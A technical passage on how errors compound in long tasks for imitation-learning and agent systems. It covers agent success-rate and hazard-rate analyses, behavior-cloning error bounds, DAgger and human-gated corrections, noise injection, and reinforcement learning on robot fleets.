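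Researchers who study language-model agents often have only the success rates for tasks of different lengths. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares such rates with the independent-error formula, using 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Long tasks have about four times as many steps. If each were like four short tasks in a row, the model should have succeeded on $0.758^4$, or 33%, of them, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper's explanation is that an agent tends to persist in an error once it has made one.

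That doesn't explain the gap well. An agent that fails the first quarter of a task and persists in its error has already failed, so its later errors can't reduce the success rate. The rate can fall below 33% only if agents that have completed the earlier parts do worse on the later ones. That could happen because small, tolerable errors build up, which would be compounding, or because long tasks are harder at each step. Qwen's steep decline also isn't typical. The ten models averaged 50.5% success on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones.

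Other data seemed at first to fit a constant failure rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analyzed the research organization METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The length of each task was the time a human needs to complete it. If the failure rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares an agent's success rate, and the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50% success at 59 minutes, so a constant failure rate predicts 80% at 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, within the margin of error.

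*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) withdrew this hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve with a parameter $k$ that equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls during a task. He estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Taken literally, this is the opposite of compounding, because an agent would become less likely to fail the further it got.

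However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make the failure rate seem to fall with length, even when it is constant within every task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure per step and the other half have 10%. An agent then succeeds on 63% of ten-step tasks. If every task had the same constant rate, it would succeed on $0.63^2$, or 39%, of twenty-step tasks. It actually succeeds on 47%, because most of the tasks it completes are easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original analysis. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted, however precise, can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

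Running the same task more than once provides some of the missing information. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. If the rate rises during a task, two short successes are more likely than one long one, because neither short run reaches the later stretch where the failure rate is higher. If the rate falls, the single long success is more likely. Zhao applied this test to METR's data, using runs from different batches because runs launched together may share faults that look like a rising rate. For the five frontier models in one release of the data, the results were evidence against a constant or falling rate. In another release, the results depended on how the human times had been obtained.

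The test assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer, which can't be confirmed from these data. The apparent rise could also come from tasks that are much harder or easier than one would expect from their human times. Researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to separate the two explanations.

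## When error grows more slowly or faster than quadratically

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound limits the total cost to quadratic growth if the per-step error $\epsilon$ stays the same as the task gets longer. But robots are usually trained on a fixed number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more examples of the expert's actions. If the per-step error falls as a result, the total cost can grow more slowly than $T^2$, as Foster and colleagues proved under certain conditions. Under other conditions, especially when actions are continuous, the cost can grow exponentially.

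### Counting whole demonstrations

Foster and colleagues study behavior cloning with the *logarithmic loss*. The policy gives each possible action a probability, and its penalty at each step is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to the expert's action. A policy that gave this action 99% pays 0.01, and one that gave it 1% pays 4.6. With $N$ demonstrations of $T$ steps, training picks

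$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

where $\Pi$ is the *policy class*, the set of policies that training can choose from. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the formula selects the policy that makes the expert's complete sequences of actions most probable. Language models train on the same loss, with the next piece of text as the action.

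The main result assumes *realizability*, which means that the policy class contains the expert. It gives its best rates when the policy also shares its parameters across time steps, as ALVINN did by using one network for the whole drive. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

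$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The length of the task doesn't appear.

The reason is easiest to see when all the candidate policies are deterministic and training finds one that matches every demonstration exactly. Consider a candidate that would disagree with the expert at least once in a fraction $p$ of the expert's runs. The chance that $N$ demonstrations all fail to expose it is $(1-p)^N$. The chance that any candidate this bad or worse survives is therefore at most $|\Pi|(1-p)^N$, which is less than $|\Pi|e^{-pN}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

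$$p = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 1\%$, $p$ is about 1.8%. This value is the same whether the demonstrations have 10 steps or 10,000, because a single disagreement at any step eliminates a candidate.

This $p$ describes the expert's runs, but a run by the learner is equally likely to contain a disagreement, because the two stay in the same states as long as they choose the same actions, as in Ross and Bagnell's proof. A run with a disagreement loses at most $R$, so the expected shortfall is at most $Rp$. The older analysis started from the average error per step, so it had to allow for every error falling in a different run, which adds the extra factor of $T$.

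The $T^2\epsilon$ bound still holds. If 1.8% of runs contain one disagreement each in 1,000 steps, the per-step error is 0.0018%, and $T^2\epsilon$ is 18. Multiplying the 1.8% by a maximum loss of 1,000 also gives 18.

The shortfall's growth depends on the reward and the policy class. A van might earn 1 for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise (a *sparse* reward), or up to 1 at every step (a *dense* reward, with $R = T$). In the table, which omits constants, $c$ is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The right-hand column counts the candidates for a single step.

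| | One policy shared by all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | $c/N$ | $Tc/N$ |
| Dense reward | $Tc/N$ | $T^2c/N$ |

The quadratic rate still applies in the bottom right corner of the table, where the learner has $T$ things to learn instead of one, as in the hard task that Rajaraman and colleagues constructed. Most practical systems share parameters and belong in the middle column.

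The exact-matching argument doesn't need the logarithmic loss, but it fails if training leaves a few errors, because counting errors per step then brings back the factor of $T$. With the logarithmic loss, the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the excess loss on a whole demonstration. However, this excess is summed over steps, so if a network has the same excess loss at every step, the total still grows with $T$.

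### Why expert queries bring no general gain

Methods such as DAgger let the learner ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches itself. Foster and colleagues proved that when the policy class contains the expert and shares parameters, such queries can't improve the rate in general. For any method, with or without queries, there is a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where the shortfall is at least a constant times $T/N$, even though a single wrong action in that task never adds more than 1 to the shortfall.

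For example, suppose that one drive in $N$ is entirely on ice, and that ice requires different steering. A learner with $N$ demonstrations has about a 37% chance of never having seen ice. If it then steers wrongly on an icy drive, it loses up to $T$, so its average loss is on the order of $T/N$. Practice drives with an expert in the passenger seat don't help much, because ice is no more common in them than in the demonstrations.

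Queries can still help a lot on particular tasks. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but correcting a wrong first action is easy. A learner without queries has to learn the pattern, while one with queries needs to learn only the correction. In another example, a state that the expert never visits reveals which policy the expert is using, so a learner that goes there can finish learning almost at once. The researchers call these examples somewhat contrived, but the examples show that the theorem's limit on queries applies across all tasks and need not hold for a given robot.

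### Experiments on longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks whose length, $T$, they varied from 50 to 500. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right, and in the Atari game Beamrider, the player shoots down enemies. The researchers scaled the rewards so that the expert always averaged 1. The learner's shortfall hardly changed with $T$ in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider, perhaps because longer demonstrations provide more data. Because of the scaling, a constant shortfall means that the learner loses a constant share of the reward, so its unscaled loss grows in proportion to $T$.

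In the language-generation test, by contrast, the shortfall increased with $T$. A small transformer had to complete a string of brackets by closing them in the right order. The researchers attribute the increase to longer strings needing a more complex policy, and therefore a larger policy class. As evidence, they report that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights also grew with $T$. This fits the theory, but the measure is only a rough proxy for how hard the expert is to learn. In a simple lane-changing game, both the shortfall and the measure grew only slightly.

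The conditions of these experiments favor cloning, because the learner had the same architecture as the expert, which guarantees realizability, and the experts acted deterministically. The experiments also don't show that the logarithmic loss caused the good results, since training with squared error did about as well in Walker2d and the lane-changing game.

### Random, unlearnable and noisy experts

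If the expert acts at random, one disagreement no longer eliminates a candidate. The learner has to estimate probabilities, and the accuracy of these estimates improves only with the square root of the amount of data. With dense rewards and shared parameters, the worst-case shortfall is about $T\sqrt{c/N}$. If the task doubles in length, the learner therefore needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the shortfall the same, even if it can query the expert. The number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with the length of the task if no single action can change the expected future reward by more than a fixed amount.

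Realizability is often the least plausible assumption. A person driving a van can respond to a siren that the van's camera can't record. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained camera-based learners to copy experts that could access the full state of a simulated walking body. Three recent images were not enough to predict that state reliably, especially early in a run, so the learner may be unable to reproduce what the expert does.

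When the class doesn't contain the expert, error can again grow with the length of the task. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the policy that training selects with the best one in the class, measuring how far each policy's distribution of whole runs is from the expert's in squared Hellinger distance. With the logarithmic loss, the selected policy's distance can exceed the best policy's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $T$. In the worst case, the same is true of any objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including those that use expert queries. The data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the method that extracts it is too slow to be practical. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can do much better for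 one simple family of language models.

The expert may also make mistakes that the learner is not supposed to copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose action is replaced with noise at a rate of $\eta$ per step. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed to match the noise-free expert grows like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, but if the learner can query the expert, the number grows only polynomially. If 20% of actions are noise, only about one 30-step demonstration in 800 contains none. When any mistake ruins the rest of a run, the data therefore contain almost no examples of the later steps of a correct run. A learner that can act without the noise can reach those steps itself and query the expert there.

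In one of their experiments, a small transformer learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from a teacher that corrupted 20% of its outputs until its first error and all of them afterward. Behavior cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher, while their query-based method reached perfect accuracy. With a clean teacher, cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory suggests. But on school mathematics problems, all the query-based methods beat cloning even with the cleaner version of the teacher. The student in that test had about a quarter as many parameters as the teacher, so it may not have been able to represent the teacher.

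### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues offer a way to tell when cloning should be enough. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the limits of the policy class.

In the *easy* regime, the policy class contains the expert, so more data drives the per-step error to zero and leaves no error to compound. In the *hard* regime, the policy class doesn't contain the expert, and the learner's mistakes lead to states the expert never visits. The total error can then grow as $T^2\epsilon$, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't help because they don't include recoveries from those states.

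Many real tasks may fall in between, in what the researchers call the *Goldilocks* regime. The learner can't copy the expert perfectly, but the expert does sometimes visit every state the learner will reach. Suppose no state is more than $C$ times as common in the learner's runs as in the expert's, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(TCu\epsilon,\ T^2\epsilon)$$

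The $TCu\epsilon$ term arises because the learner's error rate in its own states is at most $C\epsilon$, and each error over the $T$ steps adds at most $u$ to the total cost. For example, a van driver might spend 1% of the time near the edge of the road, while the learner spends 20% there, so $C$ is at least 20. If $C$ is exactly 20, $u = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost over 1,000 steps is at most 40, compared with 1,000 under the quadratic bound. The $TCu\epsilon$ term grows linearly with $T$ only if $C$ stays the same as the task gets longer, but $C$ could grow with $T$ if the learner drifts further from the road over time.

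Spencer and colleagues also show how to remove $C$ from the bound using a simulator and no further help from the expert. They run the learner in the simulator to see which states it visits, then give the recorded expert actions in those states more weight in training. The policy will still make errors, but fewer in the states it visits often. With accurate weights, the extra cost is at most $Tu\epsilon$. This can't work in the hard regime, because there are no recorded actions to weight in states the expert never visited.

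Researchers can easily mistake success in the easy regime for evidence that cloning works everywhere. Spencer and colleagues trained ordinary behavior cloning on 25 demonstrations of each of several standard control tasks. It matched the expert's score of 500 on CartPole and scored 5,349 on Walker2d, against the expert's 5,496. On Ant, it averaged 3,353 against the expert's 4,186, but both scores varied widely. Some earlier papers had reported that cloning did badly on such tasks, but Spencer and colleagues got reasonable results when they repeated those experiments with better optimization and different networks.

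The experts in these benchmarks are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and the learner sees everything they see, so they are easier to copy than a human driver. Foster and colleagues' Walker2d experiment has the same limitation, so its flat curve is little evidence of how a robot would do if it had to imitate a person through a camera. Spencer and colleagues recommend benchmarks in which the learner can't represent the expert exactly but the demonstrations still cover the states the learner will reach.

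### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument depends on the learner matching the expert's actions exactly, which is practically impossible when actions are continuous. If the expert steers at 3.00 degrees and the learner at 3.01, they disagree, and this will probably happen at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that a learner with enough exact samples can get arbitrarily close to a smooth function and still almost never match it exactly. Rounding actions to a finite list makes matches possible, but the rounding errors can compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proved that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with $T$ if the dynamics are stable and the policy meets a probabilistic smoothness condition.

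Stability alone doesn't prevent imitation error from growing exponentially with the number of steps, $T$. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody controls the system and when a smooth, deterministic expert does. They construct tasks of this kind on which the learner's error in use is at least on the order of $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the expert's data, until the learner's error reaches a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

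The construction uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Let $x$ be a deviation in a direction the demonstrations don't explore, and suppose the learner responds with a push of $ax$. For one choice of parameters, the next deviation is $(1.5+a)x$ in system A and $(a-0.875)x$ in system B. The expert for A uses $a=-1.5$ and the expert for B uses $a=0.875$, so each removes the deviation in a single step. But each expert's response would more than double the deviation in the other system.

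The learner lacks the information to identify which system it is in. The deviation shrinks in A only if $a$ is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in B only if $a$ is between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges don't overlap, so no single $a$ works in both. With the best compromise, about −0.31, the deviation grows by 19% per step in both systems, which multiplies it by more than 5,000 in 50 steps.

Both systems settle down if the learner does nothing, but in A this depends on an interaction between $x$ and a second variable. The expert cancels that interaction in the demonstrations, so a learner that copies them faithfully removes what kept the system stable. This matters only once $x$ is nonzero, so the researchers started some runs with an action that is hard to learn exactly. The learner's small error on that action becomes the first deviation.

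The theorem applies to "simple" learners, whose policies respond smoothly to the current state, use no history, and add the same random noise, if any, in every state. It holds for any training method in which the learner never interacts with the system, so offline reinforcement learning has the same problem as behavior cloning.

Dropping any of these restrictions can defeat the construction. The researchers illustrate this with a deviation $x$ that becomes either $1.5x$ or $-1.5x$ at each step, before the learner's push. The sign is fixed but unknown, and 1.5 stands in for any factor above 1. Several policies can remove the deviation without comparing alternative futures. One alternates between pushes of $-1.5x$ and $1.5x$. The wrong push triples the deviation, but the right one then removes it completely. A policy with memory can try one push, work out the sign from the result and respond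 correctly from then on. One that picks its push by coin flip has a 50% chance of removing the deviation at each step. A policy that reverses its response at certain sizes of deviation also works, although it isn't smooth.

In simulations of their constructed system, the researchers saw ordinary cloning perform worse when deployed even as its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Diffusion policies, which generate actions from random noise and can represent more complicated distributions, did better. Committing to several actions at a time helped further, and *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for this effect. But random actions beat every learned policy, because the system is stable when left alone. Few real tasks are like that, so the simulations confirm the mechanism but don't show how often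 robots encounter it. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in error over 500 steps in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

Better data can also prevent the problem. If the expert's demonstrations spread out enough in every direction, for instance because of added noise, the error from plain cloning with a smooth policy grows at most polynomially. Knowing the dynamics would also help, since the learner could then consider only policies that keep the system stable.

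Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if a system is unstable without control, the error can grow like $2^T$ for every policy learned from demonstrations alone, even if the policy is irregular, random or dependent on history. For a task of 1,000 steps, the proof needs a state with about 61 dimensions. The theorem also covers policies that search at run time, since they still map histories to actions.

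### New sequences and new tasks

How fast error grows thus depends on the loss, the policy class, the dynamics and the states that the data cover. None of these theorems assumes that a policy lacks search or offers search as a remedy. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) come closest in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, where they remark that beating the quadratic rate requires "long-range planning" so that the learner can recover from its mistakes. They proved that the $T^{3/2}$ growth of their earlier method is the best possible in general for a learner that knows the dynamics, and that the method can run efficiently, but the method does all its planning before the policy runs.

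Foster and colleagues' result also bears on the novelty argument. Suppose someone draws both the demonstration and test tasks at random from $10^{20}$ sequences of twenty kitchen skills, and tells the robot which sequence to perform. Practically every test sequence will be new. Yet if the robot has a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, 1,000 demonstrations are enough to keep deviations to about 1.8% of tasks. The number of possible sequences doesn't enter the calculation. It would matter if every sequence needed its own unrelated response, as in Hubinger and colleagues' model, because the policy class would then have to be enormous.

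This guarantee is an average over tasks drawn in the same way as the demonstrations. Suppose the robot always opened the drawer before picking up the cup in training, but now has to pick up the cup first. Two policies that differ only on this reversed task agree on every demonstration, so no amount of the same data can distinguish them. Which one the robot learns depends on the network and the training method.

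## Expert feedback on the learner's own mistakes

Pomerleau's shifted camera images were artificial examples of how to get back to the middle of the road. Another way to get such examples is to let the learner drive, see where it ends up, and ask the expert what to do from there. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) does this in repeated rounds. Ross and colleagues designed it to improve on two earlier methods. One trained a separate policy for every time step, which is impractical for long tasks, and the other produced a random mixture of policies, some worse than others.

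### How DAgger works

DAgger starts with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any initial policy $\hat\pi_1$. Round $i$ then has four steps:

1. Run the mixed policy $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$, which takes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ at each step and the learner's action otherwise.
2. Ask the expert for the right action in every state the run reached, whoever was in control.
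3. Add these pairs of state and action to $\mathcal{D}$, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
4. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole of $\mathcal{D}$.

DAgger usually sets $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round is ordinary behavior cloning. In the simplest version, $\beta_i = 0$ in every later round, and the learner takes every action. After $N$ rounds, DAgger returns the policy that does best in validation.

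Suppose a van makes 25 steering decisions a second, as ALVINN did, and a driver demonstrates for 90 seconds. This first round yields 2,250 pairs, nearly all from the middle of the lane, and a policy $\hat\pi_2$ that copies them. In the second round, $\hat\pi_2$ steers for 90 seconds while the driver turns a disconnected steering wheel to show where the van should go. The policy takes a bend too wide, and the van runs a meter to the left of its line for 12 seconds. During that time the driver holds the wheel 5 degrees to the right, but the van goes straight on because $\hat\pi_2$ is steering.

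This round adds 2,250 pairs, and 300 of them show what to do when the van is too far left. Training on all 4,500 pairs produces $\hat\pi_3$, which steers right in that position. If it steers too sharply and ends up on the other side of the lane, the third round will collect labels there. The learner's mistakes therefore determine which recoveries the expert demonstrates. Keeping the old data matters because a policy trained only on the latest round could lose what it learned from earlier ones.

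### The guarantee and recoverability

Ross and colleagues first worked out what a policy costs if we know its error rate in the states it reaches itself. Imagine a drive in which the learner steers for the first $t$ steps and the expert steers for the rest. Moving the handover one step later gives the learner one more decision. If the learner picks the expert's action, nothing changes. If it picks a different one, the expert takes over from a possibly worse position, and the extra cost is at most $u$, the recoverability. Formally, $u$ satisfies

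$$Q_k^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q_k^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*) \le u$$

for every action $a$ and every state $s$ that the learner can reach with $k$ steps left. Here $Q_k^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ and letting the expert do the remaining steps. It takes $T$ moves to shift the handover from the start of the drive to the end. So if the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon'$ of the states it reaches, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon'$.

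DAgger then has to find a policy for which $\epsilon'$ is small. Let $L_i(\pi)$ be the average loss that a policy $\pi$ would have on the states reached in round $i$. How small $\epsilon'$ can get depends on

$$\epsilon_N = \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac{L_1(\pi)+L_2(\pi)+\dots+L_N(\pi)}{N}$$

which is the lowest average loss that any single policy in the class $\Pi$ could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds. In each round, DAgger picks the policy that fits all the data so far. For suitable losses, the average loss of policies chosen in this way approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, a property that learning theorists call *no regret*. Since the loss in each round comes from the states that the current policy reached, at least one of the $N$ policies must have a low error rate in its own states. With a number of rounds on the order of $uT$, ignoring logarithmic factors, some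 policy $\hat\pi$ among them satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ stands for an amount that doesn't grow with $T$.

The bound is linear in $T$ only if $u$ does not grow as the task gets longer. If $\epsilon_N$ is 0.001 and the expert can always get the van back on the road at a total cost of 5, the middle term is 5 for a 1,000-step drive and 10 for a 2,000-step drive. But if one wrong action can put the van in a ravine, $u$ is as large as the number of steps left. The term then becomes $T^2\epsilon_N$, which is quadratic in $T$ again and equals 1,000 for the shorter drive and 4,000 for the longer one.

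Recoverability also depends on how we measure cost. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1, even beside a ravine, because there are no further disagreements once the expert takes over.

The bounds for DAgger and cloning use different error rates, so DAgger's isn't automatically lower. Cloning's $\epsilon$ is the error rate on states the expert visits, while $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate on states in the practice runs, which are more varied and may be harder to fit. A policy class might have an error of 0.1% on good driving but 1% once the data include skids. With $u = 5$, the main term of DAgger's bound would then be 0.5 for a ten-step task, compared with 0.1 for cloning. For a 1,000-step task, it would be 50, compared with 1,000 for cloning.

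The theorem also assumes unlimited practice runs in each round. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that the bound depends on a loss the learner can achieve and doesn't guarantee good performance with finite data.

### Racing, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off at any point. A human player supplied the steering labels. The learner was a linear function that set the steering from a 25-by-19-pixel image five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 decisions. As in the racing game that Bagnell described, more recorded laps didn't improve behavior cloning. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. The older mixture method still averaged about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

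This is a favorable case, because the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so no mistake can ruin the rest of a lap. Foster and colleagues found that expert queries bring no general gain when the policy class contains the expert. The result here is compatible with that finding, because a linear function of 475 pixels is very unlikely to match a human player exactly.

In Super Mario Bros., the character must run through a stage without falling into gaps or touching enemies. The score was the average distance covered on randomly generated stages about 4,250 units long. Cloning stalled early here too. Its Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away and never showed what to do right next to one. DAgger's Mario got stuck in the same places during practice, but the expert labeled the correct actions there, and it learned to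 get out.

After 20 rounds of 5,000 decisions each, the best version of DAgger, which halved the chance of using the expert's action every round, averaged 3,030 units. The version that gave the learner full control after the first round averaged 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggest that this version collected too much data of Mario stuck in the same spot, while occasional expert actions in the other freed him to reach more varied states.

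The third test was reading handwritten words one letter at a time, using about 6,600 words. The "action" is the predicted letter, which the program uses to help predict the next one. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% of them right. Training with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised this to 83.6%. DAgger, which trains on the program's own earlier predictions, reached 85.5%. The gain is small, probably because a wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input.

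### Labels from search

The Mario expert was a near-optimal planner that could see the game's internal state and simulate the exact result of each action. The learner was a reactive policy made up of four linear classifiers, one for each button, which received the last four images and the last six actions. The expert used search to produce the training labels, but the trained policy played without searching.

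The test stages were new random layouts, which matters for the novelty argument. A policy that didn't search, but learned from an expert that did, covered about 71% of the distance on them. We can't attribute the remaining 29% to the lack of search alone, because the planner also had information that the classifiers lacked, and a linear classifier may be too simple to copy the planner even with the same information.

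Robots can learn from search in a similar way. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on videos of people to predict the result of an action and how close a situation is to success. When a robot fails, these models generate and rank corrective actions, which become training data for the next policy. Success on seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81% without human intervention. Unlike the Mario planner, this system learned its predictions from data, so its labels can be wrong.

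### Corrections from people

DAgger is awkward to use with a human expert. Someone turning a disconnected steering wheel gets no feedback from the vehicle, which makes it hard to steer naturally. Randomly sharing control between the driver and the policy isn't much better, because the vehicle responds to the driver only some of the time, which feels like a delay and can lead to overcorrection. Sharing control also puts a half-trained policy in charge of a real vehicle.

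Human-gated DAgger, introduced in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), lets the learner steer the car until the human expert sees it getting into trouble. The expert then takes over, brings the car back to safety, and returns control. Only the expert's actions during these takeovers go into the dataset, so the expert was driving when each label was recorded.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All the policies started from the same 10,000 expert labels. In the road test, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger did neither. But the collision rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies drove only about a kilometer each, and Kelly and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned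 faster and more steadily than the other methods.

With human gating, the dataset contains examples of how to get out of trouble, but no labels for the moments just before the takeover, when the learner was making its mistake. The road test doesn't measure the effect of these missing labels. DAgger's guarantee also doesn't directly apply, because its proof requires labels for all the states the learner reaches. The method is unsuitable if a person can't spot and respond to danger in time.

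The robot can also decide when to ask for help. ThriftyDAgger, which *Physical AI* describes, requests a takeover when several copies of the policy predict different actions, which suggests an unfamiliar state, or when it estimates that the task is likely to fail. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) bases the decision on a general-purpose model of progress through a task. With these methods, a person doesn't have to watch constantly, but the robot won't ask for help if it doesn't recognize its own mistake.

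Kelly and colleagues found evidence that disagreement among several networks they had trained is a useful warning sign. They measured how much the networks' outputs differed and set a threshold based on when people had intervened. In simulation, the policy had about 12 times as many collisions per meter when disagreement at the start was above the threshold as when it was below.

### Noise during demonstrations

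*Noise injection* collects recoveries without putting the learner in control. Random disturbances push the expert off course during the demonstration. For example, the van might swerve a few degrees more than the driver intended, and the driver has to correct it. The dataset records the steering the driver chose, without the noise. The method resembles Pomerleau's shifted images, except that the van really moves off course and the driver makes the corrections that Pomerleau calculated.

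Noise added to the expert's actions should resemble the mistakes the learner will make. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) trained a first policy on some demonstrations and measured how its actions differed from the expert's. It then gave the noise the same pattern of errors and scaled it to the total error expected from the final policy. In simulated walking and running tasks, DART did as well as DAgger. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid figure, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas DAgger's practice runs earned over 80% less than the expert. Noise of equal size in every direction worked poorly and led to unsafe policies.

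Four people also used DART to teach a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle at the back of a cupboard. With 40 demonstrations, the robot succeeded 79% of the time with DART and 49% with cloning. Doubling the noise lowered DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because it made the robot too hard to control. Laskey and colleagues note that noise doesn't help if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. Foster and colleagues found cloning sufficient under the same condition.

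Noise injection still relies on a guess about where the learner will go. A small random swerve produces training examples of returning from half a meter off the line, but noise produces examples of getting Mario away from a wall only if it happens to push him against one.

### Rewards in place of labels

An expert label tells the learner which action to take. In reinforcement learning, the learner instead receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it did, and has to work out which of its actions were responsible. This is harder, but it doesn't require anyone to know the right action, and the learner can become better than the expert.

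Recent robot systems combine the two. Most start with a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained such a model with a method called RECAP. Robots attempt a task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. An action that leads to more progress than this network predicted is marked as positive in the training data. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, with the mark as an extra input. When the trained policy is used, it always receives the positive mark.

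The second network resembles the evaluation stage of a search, but in this basic form it is used only during training. The deployed policy doesn't generate several actions and choose the best. Before it moves, it writes a short description of the next subtask, such as picking up the coffee cup, but it can do this without comparing alternatives.

Compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Corrections weren't always necessary. In one test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led to failure. After two rounds of 600 attempts with no corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

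Amin and colleagues argue that corrections alone don't provide ideal supervision, "in contrast to theory". Taking over disrupts the robot's run, people correct inconsistently, and they can't easily improve subtle things such as speed. The theory allows for part of this, since DAgger is guaranteed only to approach the expert's performance and inconsistent labels raise $\epsilon_N$.

Two studies compared corrections with rewards on fleets of robots. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots for eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea. Each method had four hours of practice, or about 60 robot-hours across the fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots and five tasks, such as folding clothes and packing a phone with its accessories.

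| | Demonstrations only | HG-DAgger | Learning from outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all eight tasks | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues, four long tasks | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, five tasks | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% |

The long tasks in Wang and colleagues' study took three to five minutes and had five to eight stages. Their scores are averages over stages, with half marks for a stage that needed a second try, so 0.91 doesn't mean the robot completed 91% of its attempts. Rewards helped most on these tasks. Wang and colleagues say this is because a success at the end can raise the estimated value of earlier actions. HG-DAgger raised the score for packing shoes from 0.70 to 0.90 but lowered the score for making tea from 0.64 to 0.60.

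This comparison doesn't cleanly test rewards against corrections, because the reinforcement-learning system also used human interventions and learned from failed attempts and exploratory data. Wang and colleagues describe their version of HG-DAgger as training on successful practice runs, which differs from Kelly and colleagues' original.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* used outcomes more simply. After training with HG-DAgger, the robots practiced without corrections, and people only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded. When an attempt failed, the system looked for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot and trained more heavily on the actions taken there. In an experiment with 16 robots packing phones, removing this retrieval step reduced success from 86.7% to 64.2%.

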